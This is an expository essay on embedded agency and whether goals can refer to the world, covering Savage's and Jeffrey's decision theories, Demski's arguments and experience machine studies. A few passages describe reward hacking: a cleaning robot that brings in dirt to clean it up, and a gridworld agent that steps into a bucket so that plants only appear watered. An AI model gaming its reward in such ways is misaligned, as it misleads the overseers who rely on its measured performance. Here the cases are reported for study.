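# Embedded agency and the assumption that goals can simply refer to the world

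## What it means for a goal to be about the world

Embedded agency, a topic in the theory of rational choice and artificial intelligence, concerns agents that are physical parts of the environment they model and act on, as every person and robot is. Pace and Noosphere89 write in *Embedded Agency*, a reference entry on a forum for AI alignment research, that an account of rational agents has to allow for their being inside the world they are trying to affect, yet much of the basic theory implicitly separates an agent from the things its beliefs are about. This separation matters for goals in particular. The usual advice to a rational agent is to choose the action that makes the world best, or best on average where the results are uncertain. That advice seems to treat the world as an object that can be scored, but for an agent inside the world it is much less clear what would be scored or who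 would score it.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent considers better. In the standard theory, an action's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. A *world state* is a complete description of one way the world could be. A *world model* is the agent's internal representation of its environment, which it uses to predict what will happen. The *ontology* of a world model is the set of kinds of things and properties it contains, such as atoms in one model and tables or people in another. A *referent* is the thing in the world that a term, or part of a model, is about. For example, the referent of "Everest" is a certain mountain.

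An *embedded agent* is a physical part of its environment. Theorists model its opposite, the *dualistic agent*, as separate from the environment and connected to it only by fixed inputs and outputs. The line between agent and environment is called the *Cartesian boundary*, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* gives the usual formal version, in which the agent and the environment are two separate computing machines that exchange only sensory information and motor commands. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* that nothing that happens in such a universe can kill the agent or change how it thinks. Real agents have no such protection, since a person can eat a mushroom that alters their thinking or drop an anvil on their own head.

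The dualistic assumption, that an agent is cleanly separated from its environment, is a simplification that nobody believes of actual robots. It is harmless enough for a chess program, and it remains the normal one. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, called it ubiquitous in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still described it as the typical assumption in single-agent learning.

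### A floor of nine cells

Picture a designer looking down on a floor of nine cells, three by three. Each cell is either clean or dirty, and a small robot moves about and cleans. The designer writes the state of the floor as nine digits, one for each cell, with 1 for clean and 0 for dirty. There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to fill in the digits, so there are 512 world states. The utility function adds the digits up:

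U(w) = w₁ + w₂ + … + w₉

A utility function over "the world" looks trivial here. A spotless floor scores 9, and the designer picks an action by predicting the floor each available action would leave and choosing the one with the highest score. Uncertainty adds only a little arithmetic. If there is a 0.3 chance that the cell under the robot is dirty, cleaning it raises the expected score by 0.3, while moving to the next cell doesn't raise it on that step.

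An earlier version of this example appears in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, where Russell and Norvig (1995) warn against scoring a cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it picks up, since a clever one would bring in a load each morning and clean it up again. It is better to measure how clean the floor is, though that is harder than weighing dirt. A later edition's chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, describes a floor of two squares and awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. A very simple rule (clean if there is dirt, otherwise move to the other square) does at least as well there as any other, provided that the layout is known in advance, clean squares stay clean, and the robot correctly perceives where it is and whether there is dirt. The chapter also insists on scoring states of the environment and never states of the agent, because an agent judged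 by its own satisfaction could get a perfect score by deluding itself. This sound advice assumes that someone can tell the two kinds of state apart.

The robot's machinery now sits on the floor. Its body occupies one cell at a time. A camera is in one corner cell, and a memory in another holds nine bits, which are the robot's map of which cells are clean. A third corner holds a counter showing the current score, from 0 to 9, which the robot reads to check its performance. The body can share a cell with any of these. This setup raises several questions that the designer had answered without noticing.

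One question is what a world state includes. The nine digits no longer describe everything on the floor. The body can be in any of nine places, the memory can hold any of 512 maps and the counter any of ten numbers, which makes 512 × 9 × 512 × 10, or about 23.6 million states, without counting the camera. Somebody also has to decide whether dust under the counter is dirt. *Intelligent Agents* gives a similar example. A taxi could be in the same place at the same time but heading for a different destination, so the chapter treats the destination as part of the agent's internal state, not the state of the world. That option isn't available here because the memory sits in a corner cell, so two floors with the same dirt and different maps are different world states. The designer's rule gives them the same score, which may well be right, but doing so is now a decision that somebody has made.

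The words in a goal can also refer to more than one thing. The designer could point at the middle cell, but the robot has only the fifth bit of its memory, which is connected to that cell by a camera and some wiring. If something knocks the camera askew by one cell, the fifth bit will track the cell next door. "The number of clean cells" could therefore mean at least four things: the number of cells that are free of dirt, the number that look clean to the camera, the number that the memory records as clean, or the figure on the counter. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* draws a similar set of distinctions, between the state of the environment, the observation, the agent's internal state and its action, and notes that for humans different states of the environment can produce the same observation. While everything works, the four numbers are the same, so the designer never has to say which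 one was meant.

A more complete physical description would not obviously settle what a goal is about. *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* uses the example of a bacterium that biologists can simulate well enough to predict every experiment. Biologists say that such an organism processes information and makes decisions, so it presumably contains a world model and something like a utility function. The essay's question is which equations one would have to solve to find them. On the nine-cell floor, the designer can skip this step because they already know which corner holds the memory and which bit stands for which cell.

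The counter raises a different problem, since the robot can now drive into it. Leike and colleagues published a similar case. Their test worlds are grids of at most ten cells by ten, and in one of them an agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, and the agent receives reward for every plant that *appears* watered. One cell contains a bucket, which the designer "did not plan for". An agent that steps into it sees all the plants as watered, though the plants haven't changed. The researchers kept a second scoring rule, hidden from the agent, which counted the plants that really were watered. This rule corresponds to the nine-cell designer, above the grid. They trained two learning algorithms on their worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly by the hidden rule wherever the two rules differed. The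 researchers expected this because neither algorithm had any means of dealing with the difference. They also fairly ask how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket only changes what it sees, rather than watering every plant at once like a sprinkler. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since used the same worlds, including the tomato one, with agents built on language models.

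Suppose next that the robot gets a better camera that registers single grains of dust, and every cell turns out to have some. The robot's new model includes grains, positions and perhaps densities, but not "clean". The designer, looking from above, never had to say how many grains make a cell dirty or whether pollen counts, because w₁ to w₉ already had a dirt detector built in. Demski makes the general point in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*: if a complete description of the universe is a description of quarks, and the utility function is about beauty or consciousness, then the function itself has to contain a detector for beauty or consciousness.

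The robot's memory is also too small for the new list of states, since nine bits can distinguish only 512 cases and there are now more than 23 million. Adding memory does not solve this, because each added bit doubles both the number of maps the memory can hold and the number of states the floor can be in. A memory cannot keep a separate entry for every state of a world that contains the memory itself and anything else that varies. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this limit by defining an agent as an automaton inside its environment and bounding the agent's capacity by the number of its internal states.

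How much this matters depends on what the memory is supposed to model. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings of "world model". A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, and a model of the agent predicts actions from observations. A joint model predicts the whole exchange between them with no outside input, and this is the one they connect with embedded agency. The joint model can be smaller than a model of the environment alone. In their example, the environment has one hidden bit, which the agent reads through a noisy sensor. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss and the other holds it fixed. An agent that keeps holding keeps refining its estimate, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states. If the environment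 is paired with a controller that holds once or twice and then resets, a finite number of states is enough, because the joint model covers only the exchanges that this pairing produces. It predicts those exchanges without describing what the agent or the environment is made of, so it does not represent the camera or the memory.

The last question is how the robot chooses between actions. The designer compared actions by supposing first that the robot cleans and then that it moves. But the robot's memory is now on the floor, and so is the mechanism that turns the memory's contents into a movement. If that mechanism is deterministic, a complete description of the floor already settles what the robot will do next. The designer can still change a cell from outside the floor to see what would have followed, but the robot has no outside position from which to do the same. In *Embedded Agency*,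 Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the action such an agent takes as just another fact about its environment.

### Six assumptions

Behind the designer's one-line formula, then, stood at least these assumptions:

1. *Complete states.* There is a given set of full world states for the goal to score. On the bare floor these were the 512 strings of digits.
2. *Settled reference.* The terms of the goal pick out definite things in the world, so that "clean cell" means a patch of floor and not a patch of the camera's image.
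3. *Outside evaluator.* Whatever measures success lies beyond the reach of the agent's actions.
4. *Stable vocabulary.* The terms of the goal keep their meaning when the agent's world model changes, for instance when grains replace cells.
5. *Containment.* The agent can hold a true model of the whole world, itself included.
6. *Separation.* The agent's choice stands outside the world, so that outcomes are a function of actions.

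This division into six assumptions is this report's own, and the literature has no standard equivalent. Demski and Garrabrant, for example, divide overlapping material into four parts. Someone else might treat the fourth assumption as part of the second, as reference that stays settled over time. Separating the assumptions is useful because a goal could depend on some of them but not others.

### Why the formula seems obvious

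The phrase "the view from nowhere", from the title of a 1986 book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, has come to mean a description of the world from no location within it. Demski uses it for a picture of rational preference that he rejects, in which beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe and utility is a function of those configurations. The designer of a toy world has something close to this view, having drawn up the complete list of states and defined what "clean" means. Someone who has worked through many such examples may go on to assume the same view of the actual world, where nobody has it.

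Perception may also explain why the formula comes so easily. People open their eyes and see a table, two chairs and a coat, with no sense of assembling them from patches of colour. If this sorting into objects happens before anyone is aware of it, a goal such as "keep the table clean" will seem to refer directly to a thing in the world, and the model in between will go unnoticed. In Demski's alternative picture, tables and quarks have the same status because the agent infers both from sensory experience, though it takes some effort to think of a table that way.

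The sense of being separate from one's surroundings may have a similar source. *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket* (Yon and Corlett, 2022) suggests that people and other animals may represent a boundary between themselves and their worlds. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside in a statistical model. Most of the dispute about such blankets concerns their place in the study of life and mind, but Yon and Corlett add the possibility that a mind represents one. This is a hypothesis about cognition, and the two guesses above are no better established. Experiments on whether people want more than pleasant experiences test a related intuition but do not settle this one.

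Specialists in embedded agency presumably feel, like everyone else, that their choices enter the world from somewhere behind the eyes. Demski and Garrabrant say they feel they really understand how an agent outside its environment works, but find an agent inside it confusing. There is some disagreement about how far to trust such reports. *We are confused about agency*, written by someone deeply involved in the mathematical study of agents, expresses uncertainty about whether the field's favourite refrain is true, and notes that repeating it also signals membership of a particular research culture. The specialists' difficulty is fair evidence that the outside view is hard to give up, but much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

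## What preferences are about in Savage and Jeffrey (from 1954)

The designer of the nine-cell floor started with a complete list of world states and gave each one a number. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known formal theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954, and as Herrmann (2023) notes in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, it is still the core decision theory in economics. Savage's definitions ask for much less than a description of everything, although the theory looks as if it starts the way the designer did. The revised edition, *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), defines the world as "the object about which the person is concerned" and a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", so a state can leave out anything that isn't relevant.

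Savage's first example of a world is a single egg, which is either rotten or not. He deliberately leaves out the egg's many other features. A dozen eggs make a larger world with 2¹² = 4,096 states, since any combination of them might be rotten. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen has a world of two states. "The brown egg is rotten" completely describes one state of that smaller world, but it is true in 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the larger one. Similarly, once the robot's body, memory and counter are added to the nine-cell floor, each string of nine digits covers 46,080 states of the enlarged floor.

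Savage's last example of a world is the entire past, present and future of the universe. He admits that it is tempting to use one such enormous world for all purposes, because in principle a larger world does no harm. His main objection is that the example is vague, and he suspects that nobody could make it precise without destroying its universality. So Savage, whose theory is the standard one, already doubted that a complete state of everything was well defined. *Decision Problems* follows him in restricting states to the features of the environment that help determine the outcomes of the available options.

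### Acts as functions

Savage describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a cook has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
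| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Probabilities attach to the columns and utilities to the entries in the cells. The expected utility of an act f is then

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × U(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. Savage remarks that consequences might well be called states of the person, as opposed to states of the world, although they can include the well-being of others or anything else the person could care about. His utility function therefore never scores a world state directly, as the designer's did. A state matters only through the consequence that some act has in it.

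Savage derives probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts, without assuming that the person has these numbers in their head. He proves that if the person's ranking of acts satisfies seven postulates, then some probability function and some utility function reproduce it exactly. This kind of result is called a *representation theorem*. The probabilities come from preferences between bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry must think rain is more likely. This only works if the prize is worth the same to them in both kinds of weather.

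If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage adds states. The two possible conditions of the egg and the two possible answers about the omelet make four states, and in each the consequence is again certain. He thinks this solution is fully general. But the list of states then depends on what the person is unsure about, and it grows with every new doubt.

### Small worlds and the grand world

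A person who followed this procedure to the end would consider every possible plan for the rest of their life, in every possible state of the world, and choose one plan now. Savage associates this ideal with the proverb "Look before you leap", and calls it utterly ridiculous as a description of anything people could do, since nobody could even plan a picnic that way. He keeps the ideal because he thinks people make real decisions by isolating a *small world*, a problem limited enough that they can apply the ideal within it. He can give no general rule for choosing a small world, and thinks the choice may depend on judgment and experience.

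*Making decisions in large worlds* uses the two halves of this contrast to define small and large worlds. In a small world one can always look before leaping, and in a large world there are bridges one cannot cross before coming to them. The paper takes Savage to have held firmly that his theory is valid only in small worlds, and concludes that rational decisions in general need something beyond it. This reading of Savage is slightly stronger than his text supports, because he also tried to work out how a small world fits into the *grand world*, the one decision problem that contains all the others.

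In Savage's example, a man named Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. These are definite prizes in the small world, but none is definite in the grand world, where a convertible is worth much more if Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm and much less if someone in the family falls ill. A consequence in the small world is therefore an act in the grand world, with uncertain results of its own. Savage concludes that a true consequence is an idealization that perhaps nothing ever approximates well, which makes the outcomes his theory rests on as hard to pin down as the complete history of the universe.

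This has a numerical effect that Savage worked out. Suppose the chance of the vacation is 0.5, and that the convertible beats the thousand dollars by 10 units of utility if Jones gets the vacation and by 2 if he doesn't. An observer who knows nothing about this asks Jones whether he would rather win the convertible in the event of a vacation or in the event of no vacation, with the thousand dollars as the alternative each time. Jones chooses the vacation, so the observer infers that he thinks it likely. On Savage's formula, the probability that the observer reads off is each event's share of the expected advantage:

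Q(vacation) = (0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 5/6.

Jones's actual probability is 1/2, but his preferences in the small world can still satisfy all seven postulates, so nothing in them reveals the mistake. Savage calls such a case a *pseudo-microcosm*. The two probabilities agree if the value of the prizes is unrelated to the events in question, as when someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. Savage felt that the danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, but he could not find a usable test for one that didn't take the grand world "much too seriously", and he counted this as a reason for caution.

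In a technical note in the same chapter, Savage adds that a small world need not have states. He says it would be more general and more elegant to start from a collection of events (rain, a vacation, a winning ticket) that contains the negation of every event in it and the disjunction of any two. He did not develop this idea, but the main rival to his theory starts from such a collection.

### Acts that nobody could perform

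A representation theorem requires a person to have a great many preferences. Savage's requires the person to rank every act, meaning every function from states to consequences, whether or not anyone could carry it out. With ten states and ten consequences, Herrmann points out, there are already 10¹⁰, or ten billion, acts, and most of them are unrealistic. Herrmann quotes at length an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a coin toss decides between thermonuclear war next week and fine weather next week. To take this gamble seriously, a person would have to believe something very strange about whoever was offering it, and those beliefs would change the probabilities that the question was supposed to measure. Jeffrey was criticizing an earlier theory by Frank Ramsey, but the objection applies equally to Savage.

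Savage's proof needs, for each consequence, a *constant act* that produces this consequence in every state. This causes trouble even in the omelet problem. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, observe that the problem then has to include an act that makes a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. In another of their examples, a traveller whose flight has been cancelled has to consider arriving on it. A person can imagine such miracles, but the theory also requires the person to rank them alongside ordinary options and give them a utility.

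Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough if the person prefers one to the other. Suppose the cook could win ten dollars or nothing whatever the egg is like, with utilities of 1 and 0, and the egg is good with probability 0.8. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet, we offer the cook the omelet if the egg is good and nothing otherwise. We then find an equally attractive prospect that pays ten dollars if some smaller event within the "good egg" state occurs, and nothing otherwise. If that event has probability 0.2, the omelet's utility is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This removes the unreasonable demand that the cook imagine a six-egg omelet with a rotten egg in it. The method covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, which Gaifman and Liu consider sufficient for any real choice. It still assumes a set of states, so it doesn't address whether a goal needs world states at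 all.

### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey's theory, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), drops the division into states, consequences and acts. It is usually named after both Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied much of its mathematics. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, an agent has a probability and a *desirability* for each proposition it can entertain. "The middle cell is dirty", "the fifth bit of the memory is 1" and "I will clean the middle cell" are all propositions of the same kind. An agent that can entertain two propositions can also entertain their negations and their combinations with "and" and "or".

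The desirability of a proposition is, roughly, how good things would be on average if it were true. One rule connects the two sets of numbers. For propositions X and Y that cannot both be true, and that are not both certainly false,

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose X has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and Y has probability 0.3 and desirability 0. Then "X or Y" has desirability (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4, which is closer to 0 than to 10 because Y is more probable than X. The calculation doesn't refer to any complete state of the world, and the agent may have no idea what else would be true if X were true.

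An "or" of this kind differs from a gamble in Savage's sense. In a gamble, somebody stipulates the odds or ties the prizes to an outside event, whereas Jeffrey's propositions already have probabilities. Herrmann, for example, says he would rather have a billion dollars than fine weather next week, but prefers "war or fine weather" to "war or a billion dollars". Suppose, with invented figures, that war has probability 0.01 and desirability −100, fine weather 0.5 and 10, and the billion dollars 0.0001 and 50, and that the three are incompatible. The averaging rule gives about 7.8 for "war or fine weather" and about −98.5 for "war or a billion dollars". The second figure is so low because someone who learns that either war or the billion dollars has happened should expect war. In Savage's theory, the corresponding preference between gambles would be irrational.

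The same fact lets Bolker and Jeffrey recover probabilities from preferences. Suppose two propositions both have desirability 0 and are incompatible with each other and with X from the first example. If one has probability 0.3, its disjunction with X has desirability 4, as before. If the other has probability 0.2, its disjunction with X has desirability 2 / 0.4 = 5. The agent's preference between the two disjunctions therefore shows which of the added propositions it thinks less likely, without anyone having to offer a bet on the end of the world. One of the axioms requires this test of whether the two are equally probable to give the same result whichever third proposition is used.

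Bolker proved that preferences which satisfy the axioms always have such a representation, but it is less definite than Savage's. Suppose one agent gives rain a probability of 0.5, with desirability 1 for rain and −1 for no rain, and another gives rain 0.6, with desirabilities of about 0.83 and −1.25. If their other probabilities and desirabilities are related in the same way, the two agents have the same preferences about everything, and you can't tell from their choices which of them thinks rain more likely. Herrmann lists additional conditions that single out one probability function. One is that desirability has no upper or lower bound, and another adds comparisons of confidence to the preferences.

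Bolker's theorem also assumes that every proposition the agent thinks possible divides into more specific ones, so no proposition in the collection completely describes a world. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* emphasizes this because it means that a coherent theory of preference can do without worlds. Herrmann thinks that people sometimes exaggerate the philosophical importance of this feature, because one can still recover a utility function on possible worlds from Jeffrey's desirabilities, and Jeffrey wrote one down in 1977. Both points seem right. Preferences can be coherent without a given set of complete states, and the theory gives no reason to think that complete states don't exist.

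### An agent among its own propositions

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, propose two conditions for a theory of agents that see themselves as part of nature. *Richness* requires the model to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about the agent. *Austerity* requires it to leave out whatever the agent is certain cannot happen. Jeffrey's theory does better than Savage's on both conditions. Savage's theory fails on richness because his agent has no probabilities for its own acts, which are functions and not events. It fails on austerity because the agent has to rank acts it is certain cannot happen, such as a coin toss that controls a war.

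A reader replied to Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein that Savage's terms are broad enough for states to include facts about the agent, since an act is just whatever the agent ranks and a state is whatever yields a consequence when combined with the act. The reply has some merit, and Savage was happy to add states whenever a new uncertainty came up. But if the states specify what the cook will do, Savage's functions have to assign a consequence to breaking the egg in a state in which the cook throws it away. The theory can include such facts only by adding more impossible combinations to the ranking, which austerity was meant to prevent. The same reader asked whether Jeffrey's theory demands more of the agent at the outset, and it seems to, since the agent has to supply a structured collection of propositions as well as a preference order.

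Some philosophers think Savage was right to leave acts without probabilities. Herrmann cites Wolfgang Spohn, who argued in 1977 that no adequate decision theory should let an agent assign probabilities to its own acts. One practical risk under Jeffrey's averaging rule is that an act the agent is certain it won't do has probability 0 and no desirability, so the agent can't compare it with other acts. A related difficulty, the five-and-ten problem, arises for agents that can prove things about their own choices.

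Herrmann also finds a gap in Jeffrey's version. Jeffrey describes an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if it pleases, but his theory doesn't identify which propositions those are. The modeller supplies the list of options from outside, as the designer did on the floor. Herrmann proposes to find the options in the agent's own expectations. If the robot learns that the middle cell is dirty, cleaning it becomes more desirable, and the robot should also become more confident that it will do so. Rain may become more desirable too, since it would wash the windows, but the robot doesn't become more confident that it will rain. Where probability follows desirability in this way, the agent treats the matter as under its control. Herrmann leaves open whether this pattern is sufficient for control or only a symptom of it.

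### The button that nobody has to press today

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* brought this older debate to the study of embedded agents in 2020. It opposes a position Demski calls *reductive utility*, which holds that beliefs are about physical configurations of the universe, that utility is a function of those configurations, and that a computer could calculate this function to any desired accuracy. The first two claims make up the view from nowhere. Demski worried that he might be attacking a straw man, but at least one reader, Ben Pace, wrote in a review that he had held this position himself and had felt dread on seeing it laid out.

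Demski offers a counterexample to the tenet that an agent's utility function is computable. This tenet sounds the most harmless, because a physical system that uses its utility function to make choices can presumably calculate it. In the counterexample, an agent has to press a button, on any day it likes. Pressing is worth 10 whenever it happens, and never pressing is worth −10. A history of this universe is an endless string of digits, with 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day on which the agent presses.

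No program can calculate this utility function, even to within 1. Given the endless string of zeros, a program that did so would have to stop at some point and print a number near −10, having read only finitely many digits, say the first thousand. If the agent instead presses the button on day 1,001, the first thousand digits are the same, so the program prints the same number, but the right answer is 10. The same argument applies however far the program reads. A computable utility function therefore can't depend on something that no finite stretch of history would settle.

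The agent can nevertheless keep track of its expected utility with very little effort. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to pressing on day one, 0.4 to pressing on day two and 0.2 to never pressing. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. If day one passes without a press, the first 0.4 drops out, and the averaging rule applied to the rest gives

[0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10)] / 0.6 ≈ 3.33.

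With these figures, everything is settled within two days. Suppose instead that the agent spreads the 0.8 over all future days, with 0.4 on the first, 0.2 on the second, 0.1 on the third and so on. Expected utility again starts at 6, then falls to 3.33 after one day without a press, 0 after two and −3.33 after three. It keeps falling towards −10 but never reaches it, because a later press always remains possible. The agent can calculate these figures without examining an infinite history, since it had a probability for "never" from the start and only has to revise it.

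An agent with these beliefs would press the button at once, because a guaranteed 10 beats an expected 6. The example comes from a puzzle about agents that keep putting things off, which Demski does not claim to have solved. The framework he prefers to Jeffrey's is based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It permits any revision of expectations that a clever bookmaker could not too easily exploit. In examples where delay brings some benefit, an agent using this framework could delay forever while coherently believing that it will stop. Demski regards that as a real problem for anyone who builds such an agent.

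In another review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, given how much remains unknown about the computable ones. She also changes the example. At the start, coin flips select a random computer program, and the button goes down on round n if the program halts after n steps. This process is easy to simulate round by round. But the probability that the button ever goes down is now a version of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, and no algorithm can calculate that number to arbitrary accuracy. Running more programs gives better lower estimates, but one never knows how far they are from the true value. In the earlier calculation, the agent was given a probability of 0.2 that the button would never go down, but here nobody can provide that figure. So when the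 utility function is uncomputable, the updates are computable for some beliefs about the future but not for others. Kosoy asks how often they are computable, and Demski's example doesn't show this.

Demski later conceded that he had set up something of a false dichotomy. He had wanted to argue that beliefs can be about events without any need for worlds, that the same is true of utility, and that accepting this makes uncomputable preferences look less strange. Someone could accept the first two claims without caring about the third. Only the first two matter for the assumption of complete states, and neither depends on the button.

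### What can count as an outcome

Kosoy agrees with Demski that a goal should not have to be about quarks or whatever else physics turns out to contain. An agent whose utility function was defined over physical configurations would need a new function whenever its theory of physics changed, a problem called an ontological crisis. It is more natural to state the goal in terms of what the agent cares about, such as human welfare. But Kosoy writes in her review that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework only hints at how to do that. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves sensibly. She does not think Demski has done this.

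She also doesn't think that solving the problem requires abandoning utility functions, since her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them, with caveats she acknowledges. Even without that theory, it is easy to see that a utility function can have a coarse domain. The designer's sum of nine digits was a valid utility function over 512 possibilities, even though each possibility left out nearly everything about the floor. Savage's small worlds are coarse in the same way. Someone who rejects Demski's first tenet, that beliefs are about physical configurations, can therefore keep a function from outcomes to numbers as long as the agent can represent those outcomes.

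Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has similarly pointed out that the theorems people cite in favour of utility functions don't require outcomes to be world states. The theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s is about lotteries over a set of outcomes, and the set can contain anything. Savage's consequences can be anything that may happen to a person. An outcome can therefore be a whole history instead of a state at one moment. The textbook rule for the cleaning robot, one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, scores histories. The bare nine-cell floor has 512¹⁰⁰⁰ such histories, a number with 2,710 digits, and the rule scores each one without anyone having to list them.

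The representation theorems are less informative about goals than they might seem, because whoever applies them is free to choose the outcomes. A robot that only drives in circles round the middle cell perfectly maximizes a utility function over histories that gives 1 to every history in which it circles at each step and 0 to all the others. A similar function exists for any behaviour. But if the outcomes are snapshots of the nine digits, the same robot is obviously failing to maximize the number of clean cells. Whether it counts as pursuing a goal about the floor therefore depends on which outcomes are chosen.

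## Whether wants reach past experience, and what they reach (from 1974)

If an outcome can be anything an agent can represent, it can be an experience. Someone who wants a clean floor might really want only the sight of one and the satisfaction that goes with it, in which case a good enough illusion would do just as well. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) tests this possibility with a thought experiment. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose the experiences beforehand from a large library, and once inside you don't know you are in a tank. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, and he took this to show that something matters to them besides how their lives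 feel from the inside.

Nozick suggests that people want to do certain things, not just feel as if they had done them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. The machine also confines them to a world no deeper than its makers can construct. Nozick then imagines other machines to supply what the first one lacks. A "transformation machine" turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a "result machine" produces in the world any result you would have produced. He finds these disturbing too, because they live our lives for us. Using the result machine satisfies a goal that depends only on how things turn out just as well as doing the work yourself, since the floor ends up equally clean. If people care about the difference, the outcomes they rank must include who did what.

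In a second version, from 1989, the choice is for life. Nozick adds the case of a man who never finds out that his critics and friends only pretend to admire his work, that his partner has affairs and that his children detest him. The man takes pleasure in being loved because he believes he is, but he wants the things he takes pleasure in to be true ("he wants them to be so").

Philosophers have mostly used the machine against *hedonism* about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the step from what most people prefer to what is good for them is at best an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction. Whether a goal can be about the world is an easier question, because the answer is yes if some people want things beyond their own experience,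 whether or not those wants are wise.

### Asking people

Nozick did not test his guess about what people would choose. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a study in which he asked American undergraduates who had never studied philosophy whether they would leave the machine, rather than whether they would enter it. Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, quotes the story he gave them. A Mr. Smith comes to your door and explains that your brain has been in an experience machine by mistake, and that a computer program designed to please you has produced everything you have ever experienced. You can stay connected and forget this conversation, or go back to your real life. De Brigard told one group nothing about that life, a second group that they were prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists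 in Monaco.

The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of the first group chose reality, compared with 13% of those who had a prison cell waiting and 50% of those who had a fortune waiting. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the size of each group as 24 students, so the first and third groups differed by one student. In a follow-up, De Brigard told some students that their life outside was nothing like their life so far, and 59% of them chose to stay.

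De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. On this view, many of his students want to stay in the machine for the same reason Nozick's readers want to stay in reality, which is that they start out there. But Rowland (2017) objects in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the story doesn't remove the bias, because it now favours the machine. Even so, about half the students in the first group were willing to give up everyone they had ever known for a life they had heard nothing about. Mr. Smith had also told them that even the unpleasant parts of their present life were there to lead to greater pleasure, so anyone who cared only about pleasure had a good reason to stay. Some of those willing to leave may simply have been curious, and 24 is a small number, but the result doesn't obviously count against Nozick.

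In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. He gave each student in four first-year philosophy and marketing classes one of seven stories. Of the 79 who got Nozick's original, 66 (84%) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the people who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the story's assumptions, such as worrying that the machine might not work.

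Another story was about a stranger called Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and on society. About 55% of the roughly 80 students picked the machine.

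The share choosing the machine therefore rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and this one. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), a set of slides for a conference talk, divides the rise into three steps. Removing distracting features from the story accounts for 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a past split evenly between the two lives for another 12. Only the last step is purely about the status quo, but the second may partly reflect it too, because people may be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. On these figures, status quo bias explains between 12 and 24 of the 40 points, which is much of the refusal but not all of it.

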